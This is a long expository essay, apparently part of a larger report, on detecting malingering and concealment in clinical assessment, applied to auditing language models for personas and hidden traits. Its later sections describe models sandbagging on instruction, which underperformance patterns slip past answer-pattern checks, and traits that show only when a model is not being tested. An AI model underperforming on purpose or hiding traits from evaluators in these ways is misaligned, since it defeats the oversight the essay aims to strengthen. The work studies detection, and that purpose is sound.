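Part of the skill might carry over. Someone who works with a model every day knows how it usually phrases a refusal or responds to criticism, and might notice when it does something else. This would work best for an obvious role, such as a pirate. An instruction to be slightly more agreeable might change the model's answers no more than an ordinary change of topic would. Familiarity should help least with a hidden trait that affects behaviour only under conditions the user has never seen. It might even make the user too trusting, as people are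 with familiar speakers.

Clinical skill alone is also a weak qualification. Clinicians' knowledge of how people present themselves could help them design an interview, but the neuropsychologists' results show that knowing a disorder well doesn't enable someone to recognize a fake. General knowledge of computers may not help either. When psychiatrists and computer scientists judged PARRY, a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient, neither group did much better than chance.

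It makes more sense to call someone an expert based on their results. An expert judge of personas would have practised on conversations with known answers and then scored well on new ones, with both their detection rate and their false positive rate recorded. These results should cover the same task and similar models, because a person who can recognize assigned characters may be bad at finding hidden traits. Professional AI auditors who search for traits that other researchers have planted in a model can build such a record.

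Practice with assigned characters would be easy to arrange. An evaluator could read 50 conversations in a day, give a verdict and a confidence rating for each, and then immediately see the system prompt, if there was one. Many clinicians probably get less feedback than that about malingering in their whole career. The main danger is that the evaluator would learn the prompt writer's habits, so the final test should use characters written by someone else.

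## How do base rates and expectations change what a verdict is worth?

Someone reading a verdict wants to know how likely it is that a flagged conversation really is a performance. That depends on the evaluator's detection rate and false positive rate, which can be measured on conversations with known answers, and also on the base rate, the proportion of all conversations that are performances. In an experiment, the researchers choose that proportion.

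### From a flag to a probability

Call the base rate B, the detection rate D and the false positive rate F. Performed cases make up a share B of the total, and the judge flags a share D of them, so correct flags make up D × B of all cases. Genuine cases make up the remaining 1 − B, and wrong flags make up F × (1 − B). Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the chance that a flag is right:

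chance that a flag is right = (D × B) / (D × B + F × (1 − B))

The interns who looked for actors among their hospital patients judged 9.4% of the actors and 2.1% of the genuine patients to be "definitely" not genuine. Actors accounted for 233 of the 710 consultations (33%), so 22 of the 32 "definitely" verdicts were correct (69%).

If the same interns worked in a hospital where only 1% of patients were acting, most of their flags would be wrong. Out of 10,000 patients, 100 would be actors, and the interns would flag about 9 of them, along with about 208 of the 9,900 genuine patients. Only 9 of the 217 flags, about 4%, would be right. The interns would be as good at the task as before, but they would have far more genuine patients to flag by mistake.

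The looser standard does worse. When the interns flagged everyone they judged at least "probably" not genuine, 56 of 101 flags were right (55%). At a base rate of 1%, only about 2.5% of such flags would be right.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The detection rate divided by the false positive rate is about 4.5 for a definite flag, so such a flag multiplies the odds of acting by about 4.5, whatever they were before. For example, odds of 1 to 99 become about 4.5 to 99. For the looser standard, the multiplier is about 2.5.

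A patient whom the interns didn't flag was only slightly less likely than average to be an actor. The interns gave no definite flag to 678 patients, of whom 211 (31%) were actors, compared with 33% before the interns had seen anybody. This supports the warning Rosen and Phillips gave to courts.

Meehl and Rosen (a different Rosen) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955) that a clinical test is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rate would by itself. The interns barely meet this standard. Accepting all 710 patients without looking at them would have been right 477 times, or 67%, and the interns' definite flags raised the total to 489, or 69%. In the hospital with 1% actors, accepting everybody would be right 99% of the time, and the interns would be right only 97% of the time.

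Counting correct decisions treats missing an actor and wrongly accusing a patient as equally bad, though often one is worse. But a reader needs the base rate even to compare results by this measure, and Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on clinical tests almost never gave it.

### Skill and threshold

The interns caught 9% of the actors by one standard and 24% by the other. A catch rate depends on both the judge's ability and the judge's caution. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime").

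The idea is that every patient leaves the judge with some degree of suspicion. On a graph, the levels of suspicion for genuine patients form a bell curve, and those for actors form another of the same width, shifted towards greater suspicion. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), is d′. The judge chooses a threshold and flags everyone above it as an actor. Lowering the threshold catches more actors and more genuine patients, but it doesn't move the curves, so d′ stays the same.

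The interns gave a definite flag to 2.1% of genuine patients. The top 2.1% of a bell curve starts 2.03 standard deviations above its average, so the threshold was that far above the average genuine patient. They also flagged 9.4% of actors, which puts the threshold 1.31 standard deviations above the average actor. The difference, 0.72, is d′. For the looser standard, the distances are 1.31 and 0.71, so d′ is about 0.6. With counts this small, chance could easily produce the gap between 0.7 and 0.6. The interns had about the same skill under both standards but used a different threshold.

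The same calculation allows a comparison with judges from other experiments:

| Judges | Performed cases flagged | Genuine cases flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interns, "definitely"** | 9% | 2% | 0.7 |
| **Interns, at least "probably"** | 24% | 9% | 0.6 |
| **People judging short lies** | 48% | 39% | 0.2 |
| **Frequent users of language models, spotting machine-written articles** | 93% | 3% | 3.4 |

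The people judging lies caught twice as many as the interns did, even by the interns' looser standard, but they were much worse at telling the two kinds of case apart. A judge with a d′ of zero can't tell them apart at all. A judge with a d′ of 0.7 who was shown one actor and one genuine patient would pick out the actor about seven times in ten.

The interns' year in hospital also looks more useful when measured by d′ than by their detection rate, because d′ takes the drop in false alarms into account. By the looser standard, d′ rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 over the year. The improvement could still be due to luck or to which interns came back.

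When performances are rare, a weak judge can't in practice make flags trustworthy by being stricter. In a hospital where 1% of patients are actors, the interns, with a d′ of 0.7, would have to raise their threshold until they caught fewer than one actor in a hundred million before half of their flags were right. This estimate assumes that the bell curves hold that far out, which is doubtful. A judge with a d′ of 3.4 could reach the same standard and still catch about four-fifths of the performed cases.

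### Why nobody knows how common malingering is

To use any of this in a clinic, a doctor needs to know the base rate of feigning there. Ali, Jabeen and Alam (2015) write that no exact rate exists, partly because clinicians don't usually check whether what their clients report is accurate. The available estimates vary enormously:

| Group | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| **Non-forensic evaluations** | 7.4% |
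| **Forensic evaluations** | 15.7% |
| **Psychological symptoms after a personal injury** | 1% to over 50% |
| **Vietnam veterans receiving compensation for PTSD** | 75% |

Some of the variation is real, since someone suing for damages has more to gain from feigning than someone who only wants to sleep better. Definitions also differ, and the figure for veterans includes people who had the disorder but exaggerated its effects.

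Other figures come from clinicians' impressions. The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter, describes a survey in which board-certified neuropsychologists estimated that some symptom exaggeration occurs in 39% of mild head injury cases and 30% of disability assessments. But neuropsychologists can count only the exaggeration they notice, and they noticed little of it in the experiments by Heaton's and Faust's teams.

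The interns' results show how misleading such a count can be. They definitely flagged 32 of 710 patients as actors, so a hospital that didn't know the true number and relied on those flags would have estimated the share of actors at 4.5%. The looser standard would have given 14%. The actual share was 33%, so both estimates would have been far too low, and they would have differed by a factor of three despite coming from the same doctors and patients.

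The opposite error is just as possible. If there had been no actors, the interns would still have flagged about 9% of patients under their looser standard, and the hospital would have wrongly concluded that it had a problem.

A researcher who knows the judge's detection and false positive rates can correct the count by subtracting the false positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the difference between the two rates. For the definite flags, that is (4.5 − 2.1) / (9.4 − 2.1), which recovers the true 33%. But someone must first measure both rates on cases with known answers. When the two rates are close, as they are here, a small error in either changes the answer a lot. If the interns' false positive rate had been 3.1% instead of 2.1%, the same calculation would have given 22%.

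### Rosenhan's hospitals

The arithmetic so far holds only if judges behave the same way whatever the base rate, but judges who expect impostors may need less proof to decide that someone is faking. The most famous evidence on expectation comes from a Stanford psychologist, and much of it is now in doubt.

In *On Being Sane in Insane Places*, Rosenhan (1973) reported that eight healthy people, including himself, were admitted to 12 psychiatric hospitals in five American states. Each complained of hearing an unfamiliar voice that seemed to say "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Apart from their names and occupations, they told the truth about their lives. Once on the ward, they stopped pretending and said they felt fine.

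Rosenhan reported that the hospitals kept the pseudopatients for 7 to 52 days, 19 on average, and that no staff member ever suspected them. The hospitals diagnosed schizophrenia in all but one of the admissions, and discharged those patients with a diagnosis of schizophrenia "in remission", meaning that the symptoms had subsided.

Rosenhan argued that the diagnosis affected how staff interpreted everything they saw afterwards. The healthy visitors took notes openly, and a nurse wrote of one, "Patient engages in writing behavior". Another had been closer to his mother as a child and to his father as an adult, and occasionally quarrelled with his wife. The hospital's summary described this as "considerable ambivalence in close relationships".

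In the first three hospital stays, 35 of the 118 patients on the admissions wards voiced suspicions about the pseudopatients, and some guessed that the visitor was a journalist or a professor. Rosenhan didn't report how often these patients suspected one another, so we can't tell whether they were better than the staff at recognizing a pseudopatient.

Staff at another hospital had heard about these findings and doubted that they could make such a mistake. Rosenhan told them that at least one impostor would try to get in over the next three months, and asked them to rate every new patient. He sent nobody, but in 41 of the 193 cases they rated (21%), at least one member of staff was highly confident that the patient was an impostor. At least one psychiatrist was suspicious in 23 cases, and a psychiatrist and a colleague agreed in 19.

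Rosenhan concluded that a diagnostic process so open to error in both directions couldn't be very reliable, but his data support a weaker claim. With a base rate of zero, every flag is wrong, however skilled the judge. The number of patients suspected by at least one person also rises with the number of people asked. If five staff members had rated each patient independently, each would have needed to suspect only about 5% of patients to produce a total of 41. Rosenhan also didn't measure how many patients the same staff would have suspected without a warning.

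His two studies also can't be combined into a measure of skill. The study with healthy visitors could show only how many impostors the staff missed, and the study at the warned hospital could show only how many genuine patients the staff suspected. Calculating d′ requires both figures from the same judges working under the same conditions.

### The dispute over Rosenhan's account

The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer used largely the published results to attack Rosenhan's reasoning. Ruscio (2015), in *Rosenhan Pseudopatient Study*, explains that Spitzer collected data from psychiatric hospitals and found that they rarely discharged patients as "in remission". If every hospital had used such an unusual phrase for Rosenhan's visitors, the staff must have noticed that they were behaving normally. On this view, the staff saw and recorded healthy behaviour despite the label, and their mistake was to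 believe what the visitors had said about the voices.

Spitzer's point matters for judging any performance, because noticing that someone is behaving normally is different from realizing that they were acting before. If a patient reported voices on Monday and seemed well by Friday, the symptoms could have subsided, or the patient could have been a researcher who invented them. Hardly any psychiatric patients are researchers faking symptoms, so the staff had good reason to prefer the first explanation, even though it was wrong.

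The journalist Susannah Cahalan later challenged the article's facts. For *The Great Pretender* (2019), she obtained Rosenhan's private files and the medical records of three of the visitors, including Rosenhan himself. Buchanan, in *Book Review*, concludes that the discrepancies she found are too damaging for the article to stand. According to the records, Rosenhan told the hospital much more than the article reports. He described distress at the voices, efforts to shut them out, and suicidal thoughts, which gave a psychiatrist good reason to admit him.

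Cahalan also identified Harry Lando, whom Rosenhan had dropped from the article. Rosenhan said he did this because Lando had given false details about his life, but Lando had also found his stay calming and supportive, which didn't fit the article's picture of hospitals. An early draft included Lando's data, and Cahalan found that the statistics stayed exactly the same after Rosenhan removed him. She could not trace the other six visitors and suspects some never existed.

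Of the three sets of records, only Rosenhan's had the phrase "in remission". This contradicts both the article and the premise of Spitzer's argument, that every hospital used the phrase. Spitzer's conclusion still has other support, because Buchanan reports that hospital staff recognized how mild the other two men's conditions were.

Cahalan found no evidence that the experiment with the warned hospital ever took place, so 41 out of 193 shouldn't be treated as a measured false positive rate. Missing paperwork from 50 years ago doesn't prove that Rosenhan invented the experiment, however.

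### What a warning or a rumour does

Better evidence on the effect of a warning comes from the trauma clinic where six actors had passed as PTSD patients. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* (Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2022) reports that after the researchers told the clinicians that some of their patients had been simulating, the clinicians identified 50% of the actors but also accused 57% of the genuine patients of faking.

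The clinicians' detection rate had risen from zero to a half, but they suspected genuine patients at least as readily as actors, so their suspicion was no evidence that someone was acting. Six actors are too few to show that the clinicians were worse than chance, but the figures suggest that the warning made them more suspicious without making them better at telling actors from patients.

A remark about one person can have a similar effect. Themantic Education (2019), a site for psychology teachers, describes a 1968 experiment by Temerlin in which psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and graduate students watched a recording of an actor. He played a mentally healthy scientist and mathematician who had read a book about psychology and wanted to discuss it with a psychologist. Before watching, some participants heard that the man looked neurotic but was really quite psychotic. Of the psychiatrists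 in this group, 60% called him psychotic and the other 40% neurotic. In a group that heard he was perfectly normal, everyone judged him healthy.

Temerlin's audience was judging whether the man was ill and had not been asked whether he was acting. Giving some weight to a colleague's opinion is also reasonable, especially after seeing only one recording. But the resulting diagnosis is not independent of that opinion, so a hospital that counted the colleague's remark and the psychiatrist's verdict as two opinions would be counting one opinion twice.

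Once experts suspect feigning, reassuring evidence may do little to change their minds. Niesten and colleagues gave 42 psychologists and psychiatrists the case of an asylum seeker with headaches and intrusive memories, who also had a criminal record and faced deportation. These details matched an official but much-criticized profile of malingerers. The experts then learned, among other things, that he had scored in the normal range on two tests for feigning.

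One of those tests catches about 90% of people who feign and wrongly flags fewer than 10% of those who don't. If an expert had put the chance of feigning at 30% beforehand, a normal score should have lowered it to about 5%. Instead, the experts' suspicion scores stayed near the middle of the scale throughout.

This result is less clear than it sounds because each suspicion score was the average of two ratings, one for how likely feigning was and one for how confident the expert felt. An expert who became completely certain that the man was genuine would therefore also have scored 50 out of 100. The experts' intended reports are easier to interpret. Averaged over all stages of the case, 48% of the forensic experts and 25% of the others would have raised possible feigning. In a further study, 92 psychology students received an explanation of the flaws in the profile and the value of a normal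 test score, but their judgements were roughly the same as those of earlier participants.

### When the base rate is unknown

The base rate of assigned characters is often available, because a company that runs a chatbot can count how many of its conversations begin with a system prompt that sets a character. An evaluator can use that figure directly.

Nobody knows what share of released language models have hidden traits. Any count leaves out models whose hidden traits nobody has found, just as counts of malingerers leave out those who are never caught. Experiments in which researchers plant the traits don't reveal the share either, because the researchers decide how many models to alter.

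An evaluator can still work out what a verdict would be worth under different assumptions. The table does this for judges as accurate as the interns and for a much more accurate hypothetical auditor, who detects 90% of hidden traits and wrongly flags 5% of clean models.

| Assumed share of models with the trait | Chance of the trait after an intern-level "definite" flag | After an intern-level "probable" flag | After a flag from the invented auditor | After the invented auditor finds nothing |
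|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| **5%** | 19% | 12% | 49% | 0.6% |
| **50%** | 82% | 72% | 95% | 10% |

Depending on the base rate, the same flag from the same auditor could mean that a model almost certainly has the trait or almost certainly doesn't. Two people who disagree about the base rate can therefore accept every detail of an audit and still disagree about whether the model has the trait. Each of them can calculate how likely the trait is if the auditor reports the detection and false positive rates, but not if the auditor reports only "we found a hidden trait."

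The base rate of hidden traits depends heavily on how the term is defined, as it does with malingering. Hidden traits might be common if the term covers any habit that changes during testing, like the type hints in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, but very rare if it covers only a concealed plan to harm users. Auditors who look for the broad kind but report their findings as the narrow kind will cause needless alarm.

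The more traits an auditor checks for, the more likely a false positive becomes. If an auditor checks a model for 50 traits and it has none of them, a 5% chance of a false positive on each gives about a 92% chance of at least one, assuming the errors are independent. Readers would need to know how many traits the auditor checked for before believing a positive finding.

A second opinion can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. At a base rate of 5%, one definite flag from an intern-level judge gives a 19% chance that the trait is present, and a second, independent flag raises it to 52%. The second flag adds much less if both judges reacted to the same odd sentence in the same transcript. A different kind of evidence, such as a change in the model's behaviour when it has no sign of being tested, would be more useful than another reader.

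Even a flag that is probably wrong can be worth following up. Suppose that missing a dangerous trait would be 100 times as bad as investigating unnecessarily. An investigation is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the trait is above about 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, a flag from the invented auditor raises that chance to 1.8%, which is enough to justify investigating, while an intern-level flag leaves it below 1%. Withdrawing a model that people depend on is more disruptive than another week of testing, so it would require stronger evidence.

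The evaluator's expectations are easier to control than the base rate. Whoever commissions the audit can withhold the rumour that prompted it, mix the suspect model's transcripts with transcripts from models nobody suspects, and ask for a verdict on each before revealing which came from the suspect model. If the evaluator flags the unsuspected models as often as the suspect one, the flag on the suspect model is no better evidence than the accusations at the trauma clinic.

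## Which interviews and tests expose feigning and concealment?

Researchers warned the clinicians at the trauma clinic about actors but gave them no method for deciding whom to suspect. Forensic psychologists, who assess people for courts and insurers, have developed several such methods. In most, an interviewer asks everyone the same questions and counts particular kinds of answers.

Counting odd answers helps because several together can be strong evidence, even though one proves little. In an invented example, an interviewer asks about ten unusual symptoms, each of which 2% of genuine patients have. If the symptoms occur independently, only about one genuine patient in a thousand will report three or more. A feigner who doesn't know which symptoms are unusual and claims each of them 30% of the time will report three or more in about 62% of interviews. A clinician relying on a general impression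 might ask about only two of the ten and forget one of the answers.

Fixed questions also make up for clinicians' lack of feedback, because researchers can ask patients and people told to feign the same questions, then publish how often each group says yes.

But a fixed list of real symptoms can teach people what to claim. *A Systematic Approach to the Detection of False PTSD* (2019) cites a study in which 86% of college students with no training and no clinical sign of PTSD met the criteria for it using a symptom checklist. To catch feigning, an interviewer therefore has to ask about symptoms that real patients rarely have.

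### Rogers's detection strategies

The psychologist Richard Rogers and his colleagues did this in the Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS), published in 1992. *Comparability of SIRS and SIRS-2 Classifications with External Response Bias Criteria* (Tylicki, 2016) describes the interview's 172 questions and eight main scales. Each scale adds up the answers that point to one kind of mistake.

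Feigners often claim rare symptoms because they don't know which ones are common. In a 2014 review of research on hallucinated voices, McCarthy-Jones and Resnick listed features that generally occur in fewer than 5% of cases, such as a voice that changes gender mid-sentence or commands the person can never resist. Someone who learned about psychosis from films might claim both. A separate scale covers symptoms so absurd that hardly anyone could have them.

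Improbable combinations of symptoms are harder to avoid. Two symptoms may each be common but seldom occur in the same patient. A feigner might claim, for example, to have lost interest in everything and to be full of new plans. Reading a list of symptoms would not prevent this mistake, because the list doesn't show which ones go together.

Another common mistake feigners make is to say yes to nearly everything. Even very ill patients have some symptoms and lack others. The SIRS interviewer counts how many of 32 problems a person reports and how many they call unbearable. Two more scales count obvious signs of mental illness and everyday complaints that most people wouldn't connect with it, because feigners often report too many of both.

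Some feigners are more restrained. *The Average Patient* (2026) reanalyzes a study by Boskovic and Giromini in which 39 uninjured students pretended to have been hurt to get a tuition discount, and rated 20 symptoms of trauma. The feigners answered "not at all" about 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores, and they did not inflate their totals. An interviewer looking for indiscriminate answers would have had little reason to suspect them.

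The interviewer can also compare what people report with how they behave in the room, and the SIRS has questions about movement and speech for this purpose. If a man says he can't sit still and then sits still for 40 minutes, the interviewer has evidence against his claim, even without knowing what patients usually say.

After the interview, the evaluator classifies a person as feigning if one of the eight scores is in the "definite" range or three are in the "probable" range. In unclear cases, the evaluator can also base that classification on a high total score. The interviewer asks 32 of the questions twice to see whether the answers change, but changed answers don't necessarily indicate feigning.

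### Volunteers and real suspects

*SIRS 2*, PAR's page for the current edition, reports a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2.5%. This gives a d′ of about 2.8, compared with 0.7 for the interns' "definite" verdicts. In the publisher's sample, where 31.8% of people were feigning, about 94% of those flagged would be feigners. If only 5% of people were feigning, that share would fall to about 63%.

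Clinicians can improve on that second figure by screening people first. *A Systematic Approach to the Detection of False PTSD* describes a 25-question test that takes five to ten minutes and identified 78% of people instructed to malinger. If clinicians give the full interview only to people who score high on this test, the base rate of malingering among those they interview will be higher.

*Evaluating the Gold Standard* (Green and Rosenfeld, 2011) combined 26 studies of the original edition of the SIRS. The later studies reported higher detection rates than the manual did, but also more false positives. The test worked better when the feigners were volunteers than when they were people suspected of malingering. It also produced more false positives among genuine patients than among people from outside clinics. Studies that compare volunteer feigners with healthy people therefore overstate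 how well the test would work in a hospital.

Edens, Poythress and Watkins-Clay (2007) found an extreme example in a prison. Tylicki gives the results, which come to the following percentages:

| Prisoners | Flagged as feigning |
|---|---|
| **Instructed to fake serious mental illness** | 90% |
| **Told to answer normally** | 0% |
| **In the mental health unit, suspected of feigning** | 50% |
| **In the mental health unit, considered genuinely ill** | 40% |

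The interview looks almost perfect with the volunteers, but with the patients its d′ is about 0.25, hardly better than the figure for people judging short lies.

However, the researchers knew for certain which volunteers were feigning, but relied on clinical judgement to classify the patients. Suppose the interview flags 90% of feigners and 5% of genuine patients. It would then produce the results in the table if 53% of the suspected patients were feigning and 41% of the supposedly genuine ones were too. The interview could therefore be very good and the clinicians' sorting little better than chance. Given how badly neuropsychologists did at spotting fakers, this is plausible. The interview may also work badly with people who are seriously ill, and these results can't show which explanation is right.

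Simulation studies, which use volunteers, have different weaknesses from known-group studies, which use real suspects. A test that does well in both is therefore much more convincing than one that does well in only one.

False positives are a particular worry with traumatized people. In a 2008 study by Freeman and colleagues, 53% of war veterans with a PTSD diagnosis scored as clear exaggerators on the SIRS, although the researchers had no evidence that any of them lacked the disorder. The calculation with ten rare symptoms assumed that they occurred independently. If one severe disorder can cause several of them, an honest patient may report enough to look like a feigner.

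### The dispute over the revised interview

Rogers and colleagues revised the SIRS in 2010 to reduce this kind of error. According to Palo Alto University's *SIRS-2 Not as Useful as SIRS for Identifying Feigned Psychopathology*, they had found many false positives in a Dallas trauma program, where most of the patients had dissociative symptoms, which involve disruptions of memory or identity. They kept the questions but set stricter rules for classifying someone as feigning based on their scores.

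Tylicki rescored the answers of 37 people with disability or injury claims whom the original rules had classified as feigning. Under the new rules, only five still counted as feigning, while 16 were reclassified as genuine and 16 as indeterminate. Of 105 criminal defendants, 52 still counted as feigning. The 16 claimants reclassified as genuine had averaged 109 on another questionnaire's measure of unusual answers, on which the general population averages 50. Some may have been very ill, but the original rules seem unlikely to have been wrong about all of them.

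According to Palo Alto University, Tarescavage and Glassmire (2016) found a similar loss in a high-security psychiatric hospital. They identified 39 patients as probable feigners from high scores on other tests. The original rules caught 34 of them (87%) and the revised rules caught 21 (54%). This comparison probably makes the original rules look better than they are, because the researchers chose most of the 39 patients with a short screening test derived from the original version.

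A lower detection rate could be acceptable if it meant fewer false accusations. Tarescavage and Glassmire found fewer false positives under the new rules, but considered their group of genuine patients inadequate for measuring them. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the revised interview separates feigners from patients better or merely sets a stricter threshold.

Rubenzer (2010) criticized the manual's accuracy calculations for leaving out people whom the interview couldn't classify. If an interviewer flags 60 of 100 feigners, clears 15 and calls 25 indeterminate, the detection rate is 60% of all the feigners but 80% of those who received a verdict. Rubenzer also recalculated the false positive rate as 3.6%, not 2.5%, and noted that the manual includes little information about how the researchers decided which people in their sample were feigning. Rogers and colleagues answered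 in 2020 that the studies comparing the two editions had serious design flaws.

Whichever side is right, a clinician shouldn't take an "indeterminate" result to mean that someone isn't feigning. Tarescavage and Glassmire found that many people rated indeterminate under the new rules would have counted as feigning under the old ones.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

Psychologists use a different test when someone claims to have lost an ability, such as memory. In a forced-choice test, the clinician shows the person a series of pictures, then later shows each one again beside a new picture and asks which of the two was in the series. Someone who remembered nothing would have to guess and would get about half right.

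With 72 pairs, a guesser would average 72 × ½ = 36 correct answers. The standard deviation is the square root of 72 × ½ × ½, or about 4.2, so about 70% of guessers would score between 32 and 40. A guesser would score 26 or lower only about 1% of the time, so a person who scores that low probably recognized many of the pictures and deliberately chose the wrong ones.

The risk to a genuine patient is usually much smaller than 1%, because few patients remember so little that they have to guess every answer. Someone who remembered only a quarter of the pictures and guessed the rest would average 45. A clinician should still check that a low scorer didn't point to the new pictures because they misunderstood the task.

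The test catches feigners only if they give far more wrong answers than guessing would produce. Someone who chooses at random scores about 36, like a person with no memory, and someone who gives two right answers out of every three scores about 48. Even a feigner who recognized every picture and deliberately chose the wrong one 60% of the time would score 26 or lower in only about three tests out of ten.

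*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that even malingerers rarely score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests and use less extreme cutoffs. On one memory test with 50 pairs, even people with dementia have scored above 45, so a score of 30 is suspicious even though it is above the 25 expected from guessing. *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"* (Erdodi, 2023) compared a range of cutoffs. A higher cutoff catches more feigners, but tired or distracted patients can also score below it.

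In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told three small language models to underperform on questions with ten options. None scored below chance in any of four subjects. The one model that clearly complied mostly chose letters near the middle of the list, even when Cacioli rearranged the options. A more careful model could avoid both below-chance scores and a preference for middle letters.

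### Unexpected questions and late evidence

Interviewers can go beyond a fixed list of questions, and a feigner who has prepared answers to the obvious ones may have none for the others. *A Systematic Approach to the Detection of False PTSD* recommends open questions that don't suggest an answer. These let genuine patients describe their symptoms in their own words and give feigners more chances to contradict themselves. Casual conversation before the formal interview can also expose contradictions, for example if someone who says he avoids crowds mentions going to a football match on Saturday.

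Interviewers can also ask unexpected questions. A man who has invented a car accident will have decided what the other driver did, but perhaps not which way his own car was facing afterwards or whom he telephoned first. Someone who was really in an accident can try to remember, but he has to make up an answer and then repeat it when the interviewer returns to the subject an hour later. If two people claim to have been in the car, the interviewer can question them separately and compare their answers. The question has to concern something an honest person would probably remember, because plenty of real victims couldn't say what colour the other car was.

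Interviewers can also gain from holding evidence back. Suppose a claimant says he can't raise his arm, and the insurer has a photograph of him carrying a ladder on his shoulder. If the interviewer begins with the photograph, the claimant can say it was taken on one of his good days. If the interviewer first asks whether he has good days and what he can do on them, an honest claimant can mention the ladder, but a dishonest one may say he hasn't lifted anything since the accident. He can then no longer use a good day to explain the photograph.

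With both techniques, the interviewer examines what people say and ignores how nervous they look. This approach also worked better in the studies of training. But an interviewer needs evidence to hold back, and a contradiction may be an honest mistake. An accusing manner can also spoil the interview, because people who feel disbelieved tend to say less.

### Checking outside records

*A Systematic Approach to the Detection of False PTSD* describes comparison with outside evidence as the most accepted way to confirm that someone is deliberately producing PTSD symptoms. It advises evaluators to collect records before the interview so they know which statements to check.

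Other people can sometimes observe symptoms that the clinician can't. PTSD nightmares nearly always involve sudden waking or a lot of movement, so anyone who shares the patient's bed should have noticed them. Family and employers can also describe what the person still does. If someone has stopped working but still enjoys demanding hobbies, the evaluator has reason to ask why the symptoms interfere only with work.

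Records are better evidence of what happened than of what someone feels. Some veterans with no obvious financial motive have described traumas that, according to the records, never took place. A military file could expose such a story, but it couldn't show whether a man who did see combat has nightmares about it.

Outside sources can also mislead. A husband may benefit from his wife's compensation claim, or he may believe what she has told him. A claimant may hand over only the helpful documents. Evaluators therefore try to speak to each informant alone and to find records that the claimant didn't choose.

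### When people hide a problem

In most of these methods, the interviewer looks for people who overstate their problems. Someone who conceals a problem may give exactly the answers a healthy person would. A heavy drinker who says he has two glasses of wine a week reports no rare symptom or odd combination of symptoms, and millions of people could truthfully give the same answer.

Psychologists have therefore designed scales to detect people who deny too much. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) lists two, called L and K, in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a widely used questionnaire. Another questionnaire, the Personality Assessment Inventory, has scales for "positive impression management" and defensiveness. For a minor scale in the SIRS, the interviewer asks about daily problems and worries that most people have to some degree, and someone who denies them all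 may be guarded.

Clinicians check these scales before they interpret the rest of a questionnaire. If the score is high, they don't take the reassuring answers at face value, but they can't tell from the score what the person is hiding, or whether there is anything to hide. A drinker who understood how the scales work could get a normal under-reporting score by admitting to bad moods and money worries and lying only about alcohol.

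Honest people can also score high on under-reporting scales. Some are unusually calm or conscientious. Others come from a background in which people don't complain, and *A Systematic Approach to the Detection of False PTSD* mentions veterans who under-report symptoms because military culture values resilience. An evaluator checking for feigning looks for answers that patients rarely give, but one checking for concealment has to distinguish a false "no" from a true one, and most people's "no" is true. A high score on an under-reporting scale is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than a high score on rare symptoms is of feigning.

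Some people conceal by hardly taking part. The revised SIRS has a category called "disengagement" for those who answer no to nearly everything, and its developers say that more than half of these people are probably feigning. Rubenzer objected that the developers had no earlier data to support the score they use to identify disengagement.

Concealment is easier to prove when someone is hiding an ability than when they are hiding a trait. The forced-choice test can expose a hidden memory, because a person who scores far below chance knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Hiding a trait doesn't leave the same evidence, because there is no chance score to compare against.

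The pattern of right and wrong answers can also reveal a hidden ability. Failing easy questions but passing hard ones looks suspicious, while doing somewhat worse on everything may just look like lower ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that a check on language models' answer patterns caught selective underperformance but largely missed uniform underperformance.

To detect a hidden trait, an evaluator usually needs evidence from outside the interview. A doctor would learn more about a patient's concealed drinking from a blood test or a drunk-driving conviction than from another hour of questions. Evaluators can also compare the accounts a person gives to people with different powers over him. A man with a bad back might exaggerate it to an insurer and deny it to a prospective employer. Each account could seem convincing by itself, but an evaluator who read both would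 know that at least one was wrong.

### What coaching changes

Before an evaluation, people can learn what to say from a lawyer, a friend or the internet. Learning the symptoms of a disorder is enough to pass a checklist, as the 86% of students showed. It helps less with the SIRS, because a description of the disorder doesn't tell a feigner which symptoms real patients don't have. *A Systematic Approach to the Detection of False PTSD* cites an experiment in which researchers taught people the diagnostic criteria for PTSD, and all eight main SIRS scales still distinguished them from real patients.

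Learning how the test works is a greater threat to its accuracy. Someone who knows that the interviewer will ask about rare symptoms can deny having them. When the law requires an evaluator to hand over a person's answers, PAR supplies templates that cover the questions to keep them from spreading.

*Before You Interpret the Profile* cites research showing that coached people get higher scores on under-reporting scales, which are meant to detect concealment. It compares this coaching with the way developers train language models to give answers that people approve of. If such training raises every model's score, a high score can't identify a model that is hiding something.

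### Which techniques could work on a language model?

An evaluator who has only text can still compare what a model reports with what it does. If the model describes itself as honest, the evaluator can give it a task in which honesty is awkward, such as reviewing work in which it made a mistake. This is probably the easiest of Rogers's strategies to apply to AI, because it doesn't require knowing what other models say.

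The other strategies require norms, so someone would first have to record how models usually answer, with and without an assigned character. A claim that is rare among people may be ordinary for a model, as with Claude's offer to deliver snacks in a navy blue blazer. Saying yes too often, a mistake the human feigners avoided, looks promising as a sign that a model is playing a character. In *The Average Patient*, 17 models playing an injured student answered "not at all" at most 37% as often as really injured students with the same total scores.

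Evaluators of models may have better outside records than clinicians. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that researchers can copy a machine exactly and use the copy as a baseline, whereas for a person they have only population norms or that person's own past. An evaluator could interview one copy with the system prompt and another without it. A large difference would expose an assigned character, but the comparison would miss a trait that came from training, because both copies would have it. To detect a trained trait, the evaluator could compare the model with a version from before that training, or tell one copy that it is taking a safety test and give the other what looks like ordinary work.

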